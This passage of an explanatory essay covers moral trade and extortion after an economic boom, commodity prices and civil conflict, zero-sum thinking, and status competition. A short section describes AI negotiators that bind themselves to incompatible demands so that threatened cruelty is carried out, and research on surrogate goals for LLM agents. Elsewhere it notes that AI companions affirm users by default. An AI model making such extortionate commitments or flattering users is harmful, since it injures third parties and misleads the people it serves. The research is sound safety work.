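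Two worshippers of different gods have little to trade with each other, whereas either could agree with an environmentalist to build a temple in a protected forest. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". If Forethought is right, partial success in changing minds could make bargaining harder. An environmentalist who converted to one of the two faiths would have more in common with the other believer than before, but less to trade.

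Growing wealth could have a similar effect. Most people want a comfortable life, which takes limited resources, and some also want things they value linearly, meaning each additional unit matters as much to them as the last. Suppose someone values a secure, comfortable life at 100 and each galaxy at 1. While he is poor, he would trade a claim to 50 galaxies for lifelong security. Once he is rich, he already has that security, so he would give up a galaxy only for something he values at least as much as another galaxy. Forethought concludes that the same bargaining procedure could have very different results before and after a boom.

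The timing also affects who has linear preferences. Few people today have views about how to use whole galaxies, and altruists are especially likely to have them. As a rough guess, Forethought suggests that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred people with linear preferences will be. Greater wealth could erode this advantage by letting selfish or ideological wants direct more people's spending.

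There are therefore good reasons to bargain early. People who don't yet know what they would want after long reflection might agree more readily to a fair procedure. Tomasik adds that, for practical reasons, the best time to divide the cosmos is before anyone leaves. A message from the edge of our supercluster to its centre would take about 55 million years. But people's wants may change after an early deal. The man who sold 50 galaxies for security may later feel that the buyer took advantage of his poverty, and the deal will last only if he cannot get out of it.

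### Why threats could ruin the bargain

Paying people not to do something gives them a reason to start. Ord mentions someone who cares nothing for animals and takes up eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering such payments wherever they do more harm than good.

A dispute over the greenhouse gas HFC-23 shows how this problem can turn into an apparent threat. Carbon-trading rules let factories earn credits for destroying the gas, a by-product of making another chemical. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argued in *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions* (2011) that these credits had led factories in China and elsewhere to make more of that chemical. After the European Union moved to ban the credits, a Chinese finance official, Xie Fei, told a reporter that factories would stop incinerating the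 gas if the trade ended. The campaigners saw this as extortion. In *Struggle over super greenhouse gas*, Meng reported Xie's reply that people had misunderstood him and that Europe was treating Chinese companies unfairly. Both sides could have believed what they said, since a warning that a service will end without payment can use the same words as a threat.

The clearest difference between a trade and a threat is that a trade leaves both parties at least as well off as if they had never met. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care at all. She can commit herself to mistreating a vast number of animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose the mistreatment would use up 1 unit of her resources and Bob would give up 100 to prevent it. If she demands 50, he does better to hand them over, although he would have been better off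 still if she had never existed. Alice's power over him comes from the gap between what the cruelty would take from her and what he would give up to prevent it. That gap could widen if production came to require very few resources.

Bob might refuse. Alice would then lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so he has reason to believe her only if she can bind herself in advance. The unbreakable contracts that would help moral trade so much could also let her do this. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, points out that AIs able to make binding commitments could each agree to cooperate only if the other does, but could also lock in incompatible demands. If Alice has bound herself to punish a refusal and Bob has bound himself to refuse, the cruelty happens even though it benefits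 neither of them.

Carrying out even a few threats could do serious damage. Forethought supposes that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and the other 99% as well as possible. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the best possible one. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. People with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so extortion could take most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

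The obvious remedy is a law against threats. Existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail and extortion but not every threat of this kind, which Forethought takes as a sign that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively.

A more unusual proposal is to give an AI negotiator a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing real harm to the person it represents. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of an agent that cares about preventing people from burning money. A blackmailer could then threaten to burn money instead of torturing animals, and if negotiations failed, the blackmailer would burn the money. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in bargaining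 strategies that makes all parties better off whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, however, and the victim may still hand over resources, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. DiGiovanni also warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might first make other commitments that rule out such improvements.

### Which moral views would bargaining satisfy?

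Forethought considers whether trade could lead to a "mostly-great" future, roughly one at least half as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. The answer depends partly on whether there is a ceiling on how good the future can be and how a moral view combines goods and bads. One way is to subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the result, so a large surplus of good can make up for some evil. Another is to apply the ceiling to the goods alone and then subtract the bads, so once the goods are near the ceiling, adding more of them can no longer compensate for anything bad.

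The table gives the essay's conclusions if a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| Type of moral view | Mostly-great future? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, goods and bads combined first, bads not much weightier | Likely |
| Ceiling, goods and bads combined first, bads much weightier | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may well be negative |
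| No ceiling, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others |
| No ceiling, bads much weightier | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, only the linear views, which have no ceiling, would still miss out. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that takes some sacrifice, and giving at least a small share of resources to the views that are easy to satisfy. The second recommendation seems hard to fault, since the other views would give up so little.

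The possibility of trade has made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. He used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he puts it at 5% to 10%.

### A million owners of galaxies

Trade between two parties helps linear views least, but an agreement among a million could help them far more. In a thought experiment from Forethought's 2026 essay, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", the essay's term for something everyone values, perhaps flourishing civilisations. Everyone values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as consensium and places no value on simulations of other people.

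In one example, a million people each own a galaxy. A galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to every person, while a galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. If everyone makes consensium, each person gets 1,000,000. But someone who runs simulations while the rest make consensium gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so each would rather leave the consensium to the others. If they all reason this way, each gets only 1,000.

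Consensium is a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The term comes from *Moral public goods* (2020), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he considers giving the coin away only a hundredth as good as keeping it. If a tax takes a coin from every noble, the peasants get a thousand coins for the one he loses, which he considers ten times as good as keeping his own. He will therefore vote for the tax but not give to charity. The economist Milton Friedman made much the same point about poverty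 relief in 1962.

Forethought also works through an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person wants basic goods, with diminishing returns, and values a dollar's worth of their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
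| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people agree to give a dollar each to fund consensium, each person gives up one dollar and consensium gets 10 billion, which he values at twice what he could have bought for himself. With fewer than 5 billion people, the total would be worth less to each person than the dollar he gave up, so they would fund none. Forethought takes this as a reason to spread power widely, provided that people can coordinate.

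The result depends on people's preferences. If people always spend a fixed share of their income on shared causes, as they roughly seem to today, coordination changes nothing. If selfish wants can be satisfied with few resources, a dictator might fund more consensium than a coordinated public would, because he has only one person's selfish wants to satisfy first.

It is also hard to get everyone to pay. Forethought examines contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar spent on consensium at one cent, and each signatory will pay a dollar if at least 900 sign. If the contract succeeds, the $900 or more it raises is worth at least $9 to each person. But one person's signature decides whether it succeeds only if exactly 899 others sign, so each person is tempted not to sign. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability,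 the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who care much less about consensium, a contract that offers each of them a benefit worth $900 for $1 succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation, but then a single refusal voids the contract.

Advanced technology creates another way to avoid paying. Someone who expects such a contract could alter himself to stop caring about consensium. Nobody would then ask him to contribute, and the others would still produce what he used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund consensium. Bargaining is meant to take people's values as they are, but the prospect of a bargain gives people who can edit their values a reason to do so.

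One suggestion in the essay would avoid free-riding entirely, but it depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice. Under this theory, you should treat your own choice as evidence of what others who reason like you will choose. If the universe contains enormous numbers of such reasoners, even far beyond our reach, then choosing to fund something they all value is evidence that many of them are funding it too, which gives you a reason to contribute.

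Forethought therefore favours taxation for now. A tax solves the free-rider problem by forcing everyone to pay, including people who never valued the good. It also binds everyone to one decision, so people have to settle who has jurisdiction before they can bargain. A majority could also ban something it barely cares about but that matters greatly to a minority.

People may not choose to fund the most widely shared goods either. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to his nation a hundred times as much as consensium. If a tenth of the world's 10 billion people share his nationalism, cooperating with them is worth ten times as much to him as cooperating with everyone on Earth to fund consensium. Better ways of cooperating could therefore strengthen rival nations instead of bringing them together.

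## Does growing wealth reduce violence and win-lose thinking?

If growing wealth made people less willing to fight, they would have less to bargain over. Drexler argues that abundance could do this, but he is describing a single enormous expansion, which nobody has seen. Economists and political scientists have studied how smaller economic gains and losses affect violence, and whether people who grow up in good times are less inclined to think that one group's gain must be another's loss.

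### Wages and the prize

Suppose a young man in the lower village earns 100 a month picking fruit. An armed band that plans to seize the upper village's treasury offers him a one-in-ten chance of a share worth 800. Joining is worth 80 on average, so he stays in the orchard. If the price of fruit falls and his wage drops to 60, he would do better on average by joining. This is the opportunity-cost effect. The more someone can earn in peace, the more he gives up by fighting.

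He would also do better to join if his wage stayed at 100 but the share of the treasury rose to 1,500, because joining would then be worth 150. This is the prize effect, which some economists call rapacity.

If everything in the valley doubles in value, he can get 200 in the orchard or 160 with the band, and he stays where he is. His choice therefore depends on whether his wage keeps up with the prize, not on growth itself. The example leaves out the risk of death, which may deter people more when they have more to live for. It also leaves out the government, which could spend a larger treasury on guards or on buying off its enemies.

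### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's long civil war let researchers observe both effects. Coffee and oil were the country's two largest exports. Coffee employs many people and oil employs few, so a change in the price of coffee should mainly affect workers' earnings, while a change in the price of oil should mainly affect how much money there is to seize.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used changes in world prices to separate the two. According to their earlier paper, *Resource Curse in Reverse*, increased production in Brazil and Vietnam cut the world price of coffee by 73% between 1998 and 2003. Because the cause was abroad, fighting in Colombia could not have produced the drop. The economists then compared changes in violence in the places that grew a lot of coffee with changes elsewhere in the same years, which removes the influence of anything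 that affected the whole country equally.

Wages fell and violence rose more in the coffee-growing municipalities than in the others. In a 2007 draft, Dube and Vargas attribute the rise in violence to lower wages, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When the price of oil went up, however, municipal revenue and violence both rose more in the oil region than elsewhere. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural-resource sectors.

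Something peculiar to Colombia can't easily explain these results, because the coffee and oil regions were part of the same country and the same war. But the results show only where violence rose more, and they come from a country where armed groups were already looking for recruits.

### Forty-six natural experiments

Studies of other countries had reached conflicting conclusions, and one prominent study found that even large price shocks in high-risk countries did not start new conflicts. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) tried to reconcile them in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* They searched more than 3,300 records and kept 46 natural experiments, studies that rely on price changes the local fighting is unlikely to have caused. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of these studies on a common scale.

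The table follows a 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. Each figure is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, that results from a rise of one standard deviation in price. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies. The last column allows the true effect to differ from study to study.

| Commodity | Estimates | Average effect | Effect if studies truly differ |
|---|---|---|---|
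| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| All, each type weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

Higher prices for farm products reduce conflict and higher prices for oil increase it, so the overall average is close to zero. The result for oil is more secure than the one for agriculture, which loses statistical significance in the last column. Effects that look tiny can still matter because prices can move a great deal. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

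Artisanal minerals are the gold and diamonds that people dig up with simple tools. They provide a lot of work but are also easy to steal, so theory does not clearly predict whether a higher price will increase or reduce conflict. In practice, it leads to slightly more conflict, which suggests that the temptation to steal outweighs the extra wages. Commercial mines are harder to loot, and the prices of the minerals they produce seem to have no effect on conflict, though four estimates are too few to be sure.

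The type of commodity is only a rough guide to who gets the money. One of the studies found that higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the bananas, but not where small farms with more workers did. This fits the opportunity-cost explanation well, because the crop is the same and only the production method differs.

Until recently, the evidence on agriculture had a gap. The only study in the meta-analysis that looked at the start of full civil wars, the deadliest conflicts, had found little effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traces this to how that study measured prices. Its price index kept updating each crop's weight to match the country's recent exports. If coffee exports collapse because a war is approaching, such an index mixes up that collapse with the change in price.

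Ciccone held the weights fixed and re-examined 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A rise of one standard deviation in the agricultural price shock reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%, for example from 2% a year to about 1.4%. Ciccone also mentions a study of 132 countries in which rising oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was mostly on land but reduced it where the oil was mostly offshore. Rebels can attack a pipeline much more easily than a platform at sea, so valuable resources may fuel conflict only when rebels can reach them.

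All this evidence concerns what happens soon after a price changes. Blair and colleagues point out that it does not cover slower processes. For example, a government with oil revenue may stop collecting taxes and become weaker over decades. The countries in their sample were also, on average, only about 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole. A coffee picker on the edge of poverty may respond to a pay rise quite differently from someone who is already comfortable.

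### What do rich states fight about?

Civil wars are much more common in poor countries than in rich ones, but war also makes countries poor, so wealth may not explain the whole difference. Until recently, though, studies found no clear relation between a country's income per person and whether it fought other countries.

In *The Capitalist Peace*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2007) argued that economic development, free markets and similar interests all make military disputes between states less likely. He later explained why a simple comparison of rich and poor states might miss the effect of development. Poor states seldom fight far from home because they can't afford to, while rich states can afford to but have less reason to take land. As with coffee and oil, an average could hide these two opposite effects.

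*Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) explains why conquest has become less attractive. When wealth came mostly from land, a king who seized a province gained its harvests and its people's labour. In a modern economy, more wealth comes from skills and capital, and raw materials have tended to get cheaper. Soldiers have also become more expensive, because they could earn good wages in civilian jobs. A rich state therefore usually does better to buy what it needs than to occupy the place that produces it.

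But development also lets states act at a distance, and Gartzke finds that rich countries are more likely than poor ones to fight far from home over policy. They lose interest in taking resources, but use force to influence how another state treats its citizens, who governs it or which side it supports.

The 1991 Gulf War involved both kinds of aim. In Gartzke's account, Iraq fought alone because it wanted Kuwait's oil and cash and would have had to share them with any ally. The United States and 33 other countries wanted to restore Kuwait's borders. Each could benefit from this without reducing the benefit to the others, which made a large coalition easier to assemble.

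Gartzke thinks most policy disputes matter less to the states involved than territorial ones, and so kill fewer people. Using three datasets on wars and smaller clashes, he finds that the more developed a state is, the fewer battle deaths both it and its opponent suffer. Better weapons and armour could explain fewer deaths among the richer state's own troops, but not among its opponent's.

A low average level of violence is limited comfort because the exceptions are severe. Gartzke counts the two world wars and the Cold War among the few cases in which a policy disagreement was fundamental, and he expects such clashes between developed countries to be particularly bloody. The classification is debatable, since he also mentions Hitler's demand for land in the east. If the Second World War was partly about territory, then an industrial country fought the deadliest war in history partly for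 land that, on Gartzke's account, it should hardly have wanted. He also cites Cioffi-Revilla's calculation that a war with perhaps 22.5 million battle deaths is decades overdue.

Gartzke wrote the 2023 paper after Russia invaded Ukraine. He calls the idea that territory brings significant power today nostalgic at best, and he does not think one invasion overturns the long-term trend. That is a fair point about averages, but a leader who wants land for reasons of history or national pride will not be deterred by learning that conquest brings little material benefit.

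The main criticism of Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* concerns its claim that capitalism accounts for the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, showed that this result depended heavily on the sample, which left out certain communist countries and everything before 1966. The analysis also included controls for region that affected the result. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, a later sensitivity analysis, tested whether economic factors were associated strongly enough with democracy and conflict to explain the link between them. In its decade-by-decade comparison for Gartzke's study, only financial openness in the 1980s passed.

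This criticism makes it harder to say how much of the peace among rich countries is due to their wealth, though it does not directly refute the claim that rich states fight less over territory. Some studies find that democracies keep the peace with each other only if they are also wealthy, so wealth and democracy may work together. If so, wealth without democracy might do much less to keep the peace.

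### Does growth change how people see the world?

People who believe that others' gains come at their expense have a reason to oppose those gains even when everyone could benefit. Economists call this belief zero-sum thinking. It matters to the case for abundance because the prospect of growth can restrain people from conflict only if they believe the total can grow.

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023 for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements: that when one ethnic group gets richer, others generally lose; that gains for non-citizens come at the expense of citizens; that when one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less; and that when one income class gets wealthier, it does so at the expense of the others. People who agreed with one statement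 tended to agree with the rest, even though some appeal more to the left and others more to the right. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with an average a little above 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

They also asked people to compare their household's income with that of other families at the time, on a five-point scale from far below average to far above, and to do the same for the households in which they, their fathers and their grandfathers grew up. Each step up the scale between generations went with a score about 0.02 lower on the index. A respondent whose family had climbed the entire scale since the great-grandparents' generation would score about 0.09 lower, or two-fifths of a standard deviation. Downward moves made no clear difference, and the researchers do not yet know why.

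This is encouraging for opportunity but is weaker evidence about growth, because the scale measures a family's position relative to others. Growth can make everyone richer without lifting every below-average family above the average. If people become less zero-sum because their families overtake others, growth that leaves the ranking unchanged would not have the same effect.

Chinoy and colleagues therefore also used the World Values Survey, which has one question on zero-sum thinking and covers 72 countries in their analysis. They compared people from the same country who were born in different years, and looked at how fast the economy had grown during each person's first 20 years. Among about 91,000 people, each extra percentage point of annual growth went with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who grew up with 5% annual growth, which multiplies income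 by about 2.7 over 20 years, would therefore score only about 0.02 lower than someone who grew up with no growth.

The association could help explain why younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones. Incomes in the poorer half of the US population rose quickly before 1970 and much more slowly afterwards. American data alone cannot separate the effect of growth from that of age, so the comparison between countries is valuable.

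The survey measured what people believe about money, not whether they fight or hate each other, so it does not show that growth ends conflict. In the United States, people with zero-sum views were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and limits on immigration. If they became less zero-sum, they would probably vote differently, but they might disagree with their neighbours just as much.

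Conflict could also cause both economic decline and win-lose thinking. A child who grows up during a civil war is likely to see both a shrinking economy and people who get rich by taking from others. The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for everything that happened in a country while one generation was growing up.

The zero-sum view is sometimes correct. In an interview for the American Economic Association's article *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), Chinoy said that people have reasons for adopting this view and that others should not dismiss it as irrational. The survey found more zero-sum thinking among people who reported that their ancestors had been enslaved, and slavery did enrich some people at the expense of others. The two villages' contest over rank is also zero-sum, no matter how rich both become.

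### From 5% a year to a thousandfold expansion

Growth rates in the 72-country comparison mostly lie between −5% and +5% a year. To grow a thousandfold in 20 years, an economy would have to expand by about 41% a year, roughly eight times the top of that range. If the relationship between growth and zero-sum thinking stayed the same at that rate, which nobody can check, zero-sum scores would fall from around 0.5 to around 0.35. Even under this optimistic assumption, a lot of zero-sum thinking would remain.

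Immigrants may be the group in the American survey that comes closest to having experienced a sudden leap in wealth, since many move from a poor country to a much richer one. They scored about 0.04 lower on win-lose thinking than otherwise similar people whose families had been in the country for generations. That is twice the difference associated with a childhood boom, but only a fifth of a standard deviation. Some of it probably reflects who chooses to emigrate, because people who think newcomers can prosper only by taking from others might be less likely to go.

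The evidence on violence also suggests that the source of wealth matters. Coffee farming reduces violence by providing wages that people would lose by fighting, and few people would earn wages in a fully automated economy. Such an economy would be more like an oilfield than a coffee farm, because people deciding whether to fight would have a great deal to seize and no job to give up. Payments to every citizen could replace the wages but might not discourage fighting in the same way. A coffee picker who joins the rebels stops earning, but someone who lives on a monthly payment could join and keep collecting it. The payment would discourage fighting only if people expected to lose it in a war.

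Gartzke's explanation for peace between rich states might not hold under automation either. Occupying a country is expensive partly because it takes so many soldiers, and machines could do much of that work. If production came to depend mainly on energy, minerals and places to put machines, land could become worth taking again, even as automation rapidly increased wealth.

Beliefs may also take longer to change than the economy does. Americans who grew up in counties where slavery was common in 1860 think in more zero-sum terms than other Americans, more than 150 years later. Chinoy and colleagues leave open whether shorter experiences in a person's own life have any effect. If childhood matters most, the people who decide whether to share a thousandfold expansion will have formed their expectations in an economy that grew by a few per cent a year.

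## Does competition for status end when goods are plentiful?

The villages' contest over the taller tower would still have a winner and a loser however rich the valley became, but growth might change what people compete over, how much they care about winning, and what happens to the loser.

### Why growth cannot give everyone the best view

The economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) makes the classic argument that competition for status continues when goods are plentiful. Hirsch separated the material economy, which can supply everyone with more food and furniture, from the positional economy, where physical or social limits keep supply from growing. Only a few houses can overlook a lake, and only one person can run a company. Standing on tiptoe gives one person in a crowd a better view, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better.

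Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo earn $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 a year. One house has the best view, and each would spend up to a quarter of a year's income to rent it. Growth then multiplies every income by 1,000.

| | Income before | Highest bid before | Income after | Highest bid after | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $5,000 | $20 million | $5 million | 3 |
| Ben | $40,000 | $10,000 | $40 million | $10 million | 2 |
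| Cleo | $80,000 | $20,000 | $80 million | $20 million | 1 |

Cleo gets the house both times. She only has to outbid Ben, so she pays just over $10,000 before the boom and just over $10 million after it. All three can now buy far more of anything that has stayed cheap, but Ben still has no view and Ana is still last. Unequal growth would not end the competition either. If Ana's income grew 10,000-fold while the others' grew 1,000-fold, she would have $200 million and the house, and Cleo would drop to second.

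Hirsch thought that growth would make this problem more prominent. As material goods get cheaper, people have more money left to bid for positional ones, so the prices of positional goods rise relative to everything else.

But the view and the rank are scarce for different reasons. A rich enough society could build more hills or simulate the lake convincingly, but it could not create more than one first place. How much abundance can help Ben depends on whether he wants to look at the lake or have a better house than Cleo's.

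### Would people give up income to stay ahead?

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to find out by asking 257 staff, faculty and students at a school of public health twelve questions about which of two worlds they would choose. In one, you have twice as much as others. In the other, you have twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. On income, 48% turned down the world in which everyone, including themselves, was richer, according to Harvard Magazine.

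People may care more about rank when incomes are higher. In one survey, 33% of people preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. In a version with all the amounts four times as large, 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead. If that difference is real, people will sacrifice more for rank once they are comfortable, which weakens the hope that they will lose interest in it.

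These choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost income by making them. Some people may also have valued rank for what it can buy, such as a house near a good school, rather than for itself. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects such survey evidence altogether and argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. Migration seems to support that view, since many people move to a richer country knowing they will start near the bottom.

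Both sides can be partly right, because people care about rank much more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post on this research, quotes a study of a random sample of Swedes, who on average cared a lot about having more income and better cars than others, but much less about having more leisure or safer cars. Another study it quotes found that rank mattered more to people for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, but still mattered considerably for those.

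*Subjective well-being*, which uses a long-running American survey, reports that happiness depends partly on how a person's income compares with that of people of a similar age in the same region and type of job. Such comparisons are one explanation for the Easterlin paradox. The economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but argued that countries do not become happier as their economies grow. Both would be true if happiness depended only on rank. Critics dispute the second claim, pointing out that people in richer countries tend to be more satisfied with their lives. This debate is mainly about whether growth makes people happier overall, which it could do even if they kept competing for rank.

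### Wanting what others cannot have

Experiments with real purchases avoid some of the problems with surveys. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value a thing more when somebody else wants it and cannot get it. In their model, the value of owning something is

*v* + *α* × (the largest amount by which an excluded person's desire for it exceeds yours),

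where *v* is what the thing is worth to you in itself and *α* measures how much you enjoy having what others want. If no excluded person wants it more than you do, the second term is zero. Suppose that a print is worth $4 to you, that *α* is 0.5, and that a stranger who would value it at $10 cannot buy one. Owning the print is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = $7 to you. If the stranger would value it at only $3, it is worth $4, just as if the stranger did not exist.

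The two economists ran four studies, the first two in a laboratory and the others online.

| Study | People | Good | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | T-shirts | Nobody barred, or some barred by the roll of a die | Median bid rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 2 | 274 | One T-shirt, sold by auction | Six bidders, or four after the die barred two | Average bid nearly 60% higher with two barred |
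| 3 | 446 | Art print | One other person at risk of being barred, or three | Average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 if the others wanted it at least as much |
| 4 | 100 | Art print | Nobody barred, or 40 barred at random | Median bid rose from $4 to $6 |

The second study is especially informative because there was only one shirt, so people could not have taken the exclusion as a sign that shirts were scarce. Barring two of six people also reduced the competition, which should have led to lower bids. When the experimenters instead barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to those in groups where nobody was barred. The pattern was the same in the third study, where the risk of exclusion made no clear difference when participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. The online participants were anonymous, so they were not bidding higher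 to impress anyone who might see them with the print.

In the third study, among people who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much, only 51% bid more as the number at risk of exclusion rose, while 29% did not change their bids and 20% bid less. The fourth study had a similar split. The sums were small, and a taste for exclusive T-shirts may be a poor guide to what people would do to keep a home, an office or a title to themselves. Nobody in these studies paid to have a rival barred. A die or a computer decided who was excluded, and those who were not excluded valued their shirts more as a result.

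Even so, the finding weakens the case for abundance. A machine that gave everyone a shirt would satisfy the people who had none, but about half of those who already owned one would enjoy owning it less.

### Goods that need a person behind them

If a good loses its exclusivity because it is cheap to produce, people who want exclusive things will look for them elsewhere. Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* describes an experiment, conducted with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued human-made art 44% more when a print was the only copy rather than one of many, but AI-generated art only 21% more. Imas thinks AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible even when buyers know there is only one copy.

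Imas argues from this and from economic history that scarcity will move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a good or service is part of what the customer buys. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. He expects AI to do to most goods what machinery did to food. Demand for human attention and exclusivity should fall off less, because people judge these by comparison with what others have and are slow to get enough of them.

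Imas sees early signs of this. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. In an earlier essay, *Someday we will all be artists*, he compares AI to photography, which put many portrait painters out of work but pushed other painters towards Impressionism and the movements that followed.

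The evidence that people will pay more for human-made work is mixed. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same painting, music or headline lower if they thought a machine had made it. But Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess the start of a short story and then to give up money and time to finish it. People who believed that AI had written the story rated it lower, but they were about as willing to pay for it and spent as long reading it. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. Research from Columbia Business School found that human-made art gained value when people saw it next to art labelled as AI-made, but not when they judged it alone. The premium for human work may therefore depend on comparison, and could shrink if people stopped noticing the machine-made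 alternative.

Philip Trammell doubts that the relational sector will dominate. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he points out that natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets will stay scarce, as human work will. People also have limited time, so they will skip even a free concert if an evening of machine-made entertainment is much better, just as few people would commute by horse even if the horse were free.

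Trammell mainly argues that people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still receive almost none of the world's spending, because people invented cars and smartphones. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that, for the same reason, what the rich buy today is a poor guide to what people will buy once AI has invented better alternatives.

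Imas reasonably answers the point about singers by noting that the relational sector is much broader than performance. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But machines may replace some of that work too. According to an ESSEC Metalab article, AI companions are always available, adapt to the user, and by default affirm users rather than challenge them. Someone who mostly wants company might settle for one, but it would be less useful to someone who wants company that others cannot get.

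This dispute is about jobs and wages. Neither economist expects status competition to end, but they differ over what people will compete for. In Imas's version, a rich person shows off by hiring a famous chef, and some of the money goes to the chef. In Trammell's version, the rich increasingly compete by owning things that also make money, such as sports teams and space companies, or by ranking higher on the list of the world's wealthiest people. Because they reinvest their money instead of spending it on chefs, they end up with most of the wealth. Another galaxy would always help someone competing for first place on that list, however many they already had. The desire for status would then be a linear preference for resources, the kind that abundance does least to satisfy.

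Even Imas's version could be unpleasant if a few people own nearly everything. Millions of people would then compete to serve a handful of customers, and their livelihoods would depend on those customers liking them.

### When designers choose what is scarce

In a virtual world, designers choose the supply of almost everything. Some platforms sell a fixed number of plots of virtual land, although they could add more at almost no cost. The exclusion experiments help explain why buyers might accept this deliberate scarcity, since they are paying partly for a plot that others cannot have.

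Technology companies have rationed other products in the same way. Imas and Madarász mention that Gmail and Facebook limited invitations when they were new. The phone maker OnePlus collected a long list of people who wanted its first phone, then chose at random who could buy one. In Imas and Madarász's theory, a seller whose customers enjoy exclusivity and are otherwise alike always gains by turning away a small share of them at random.

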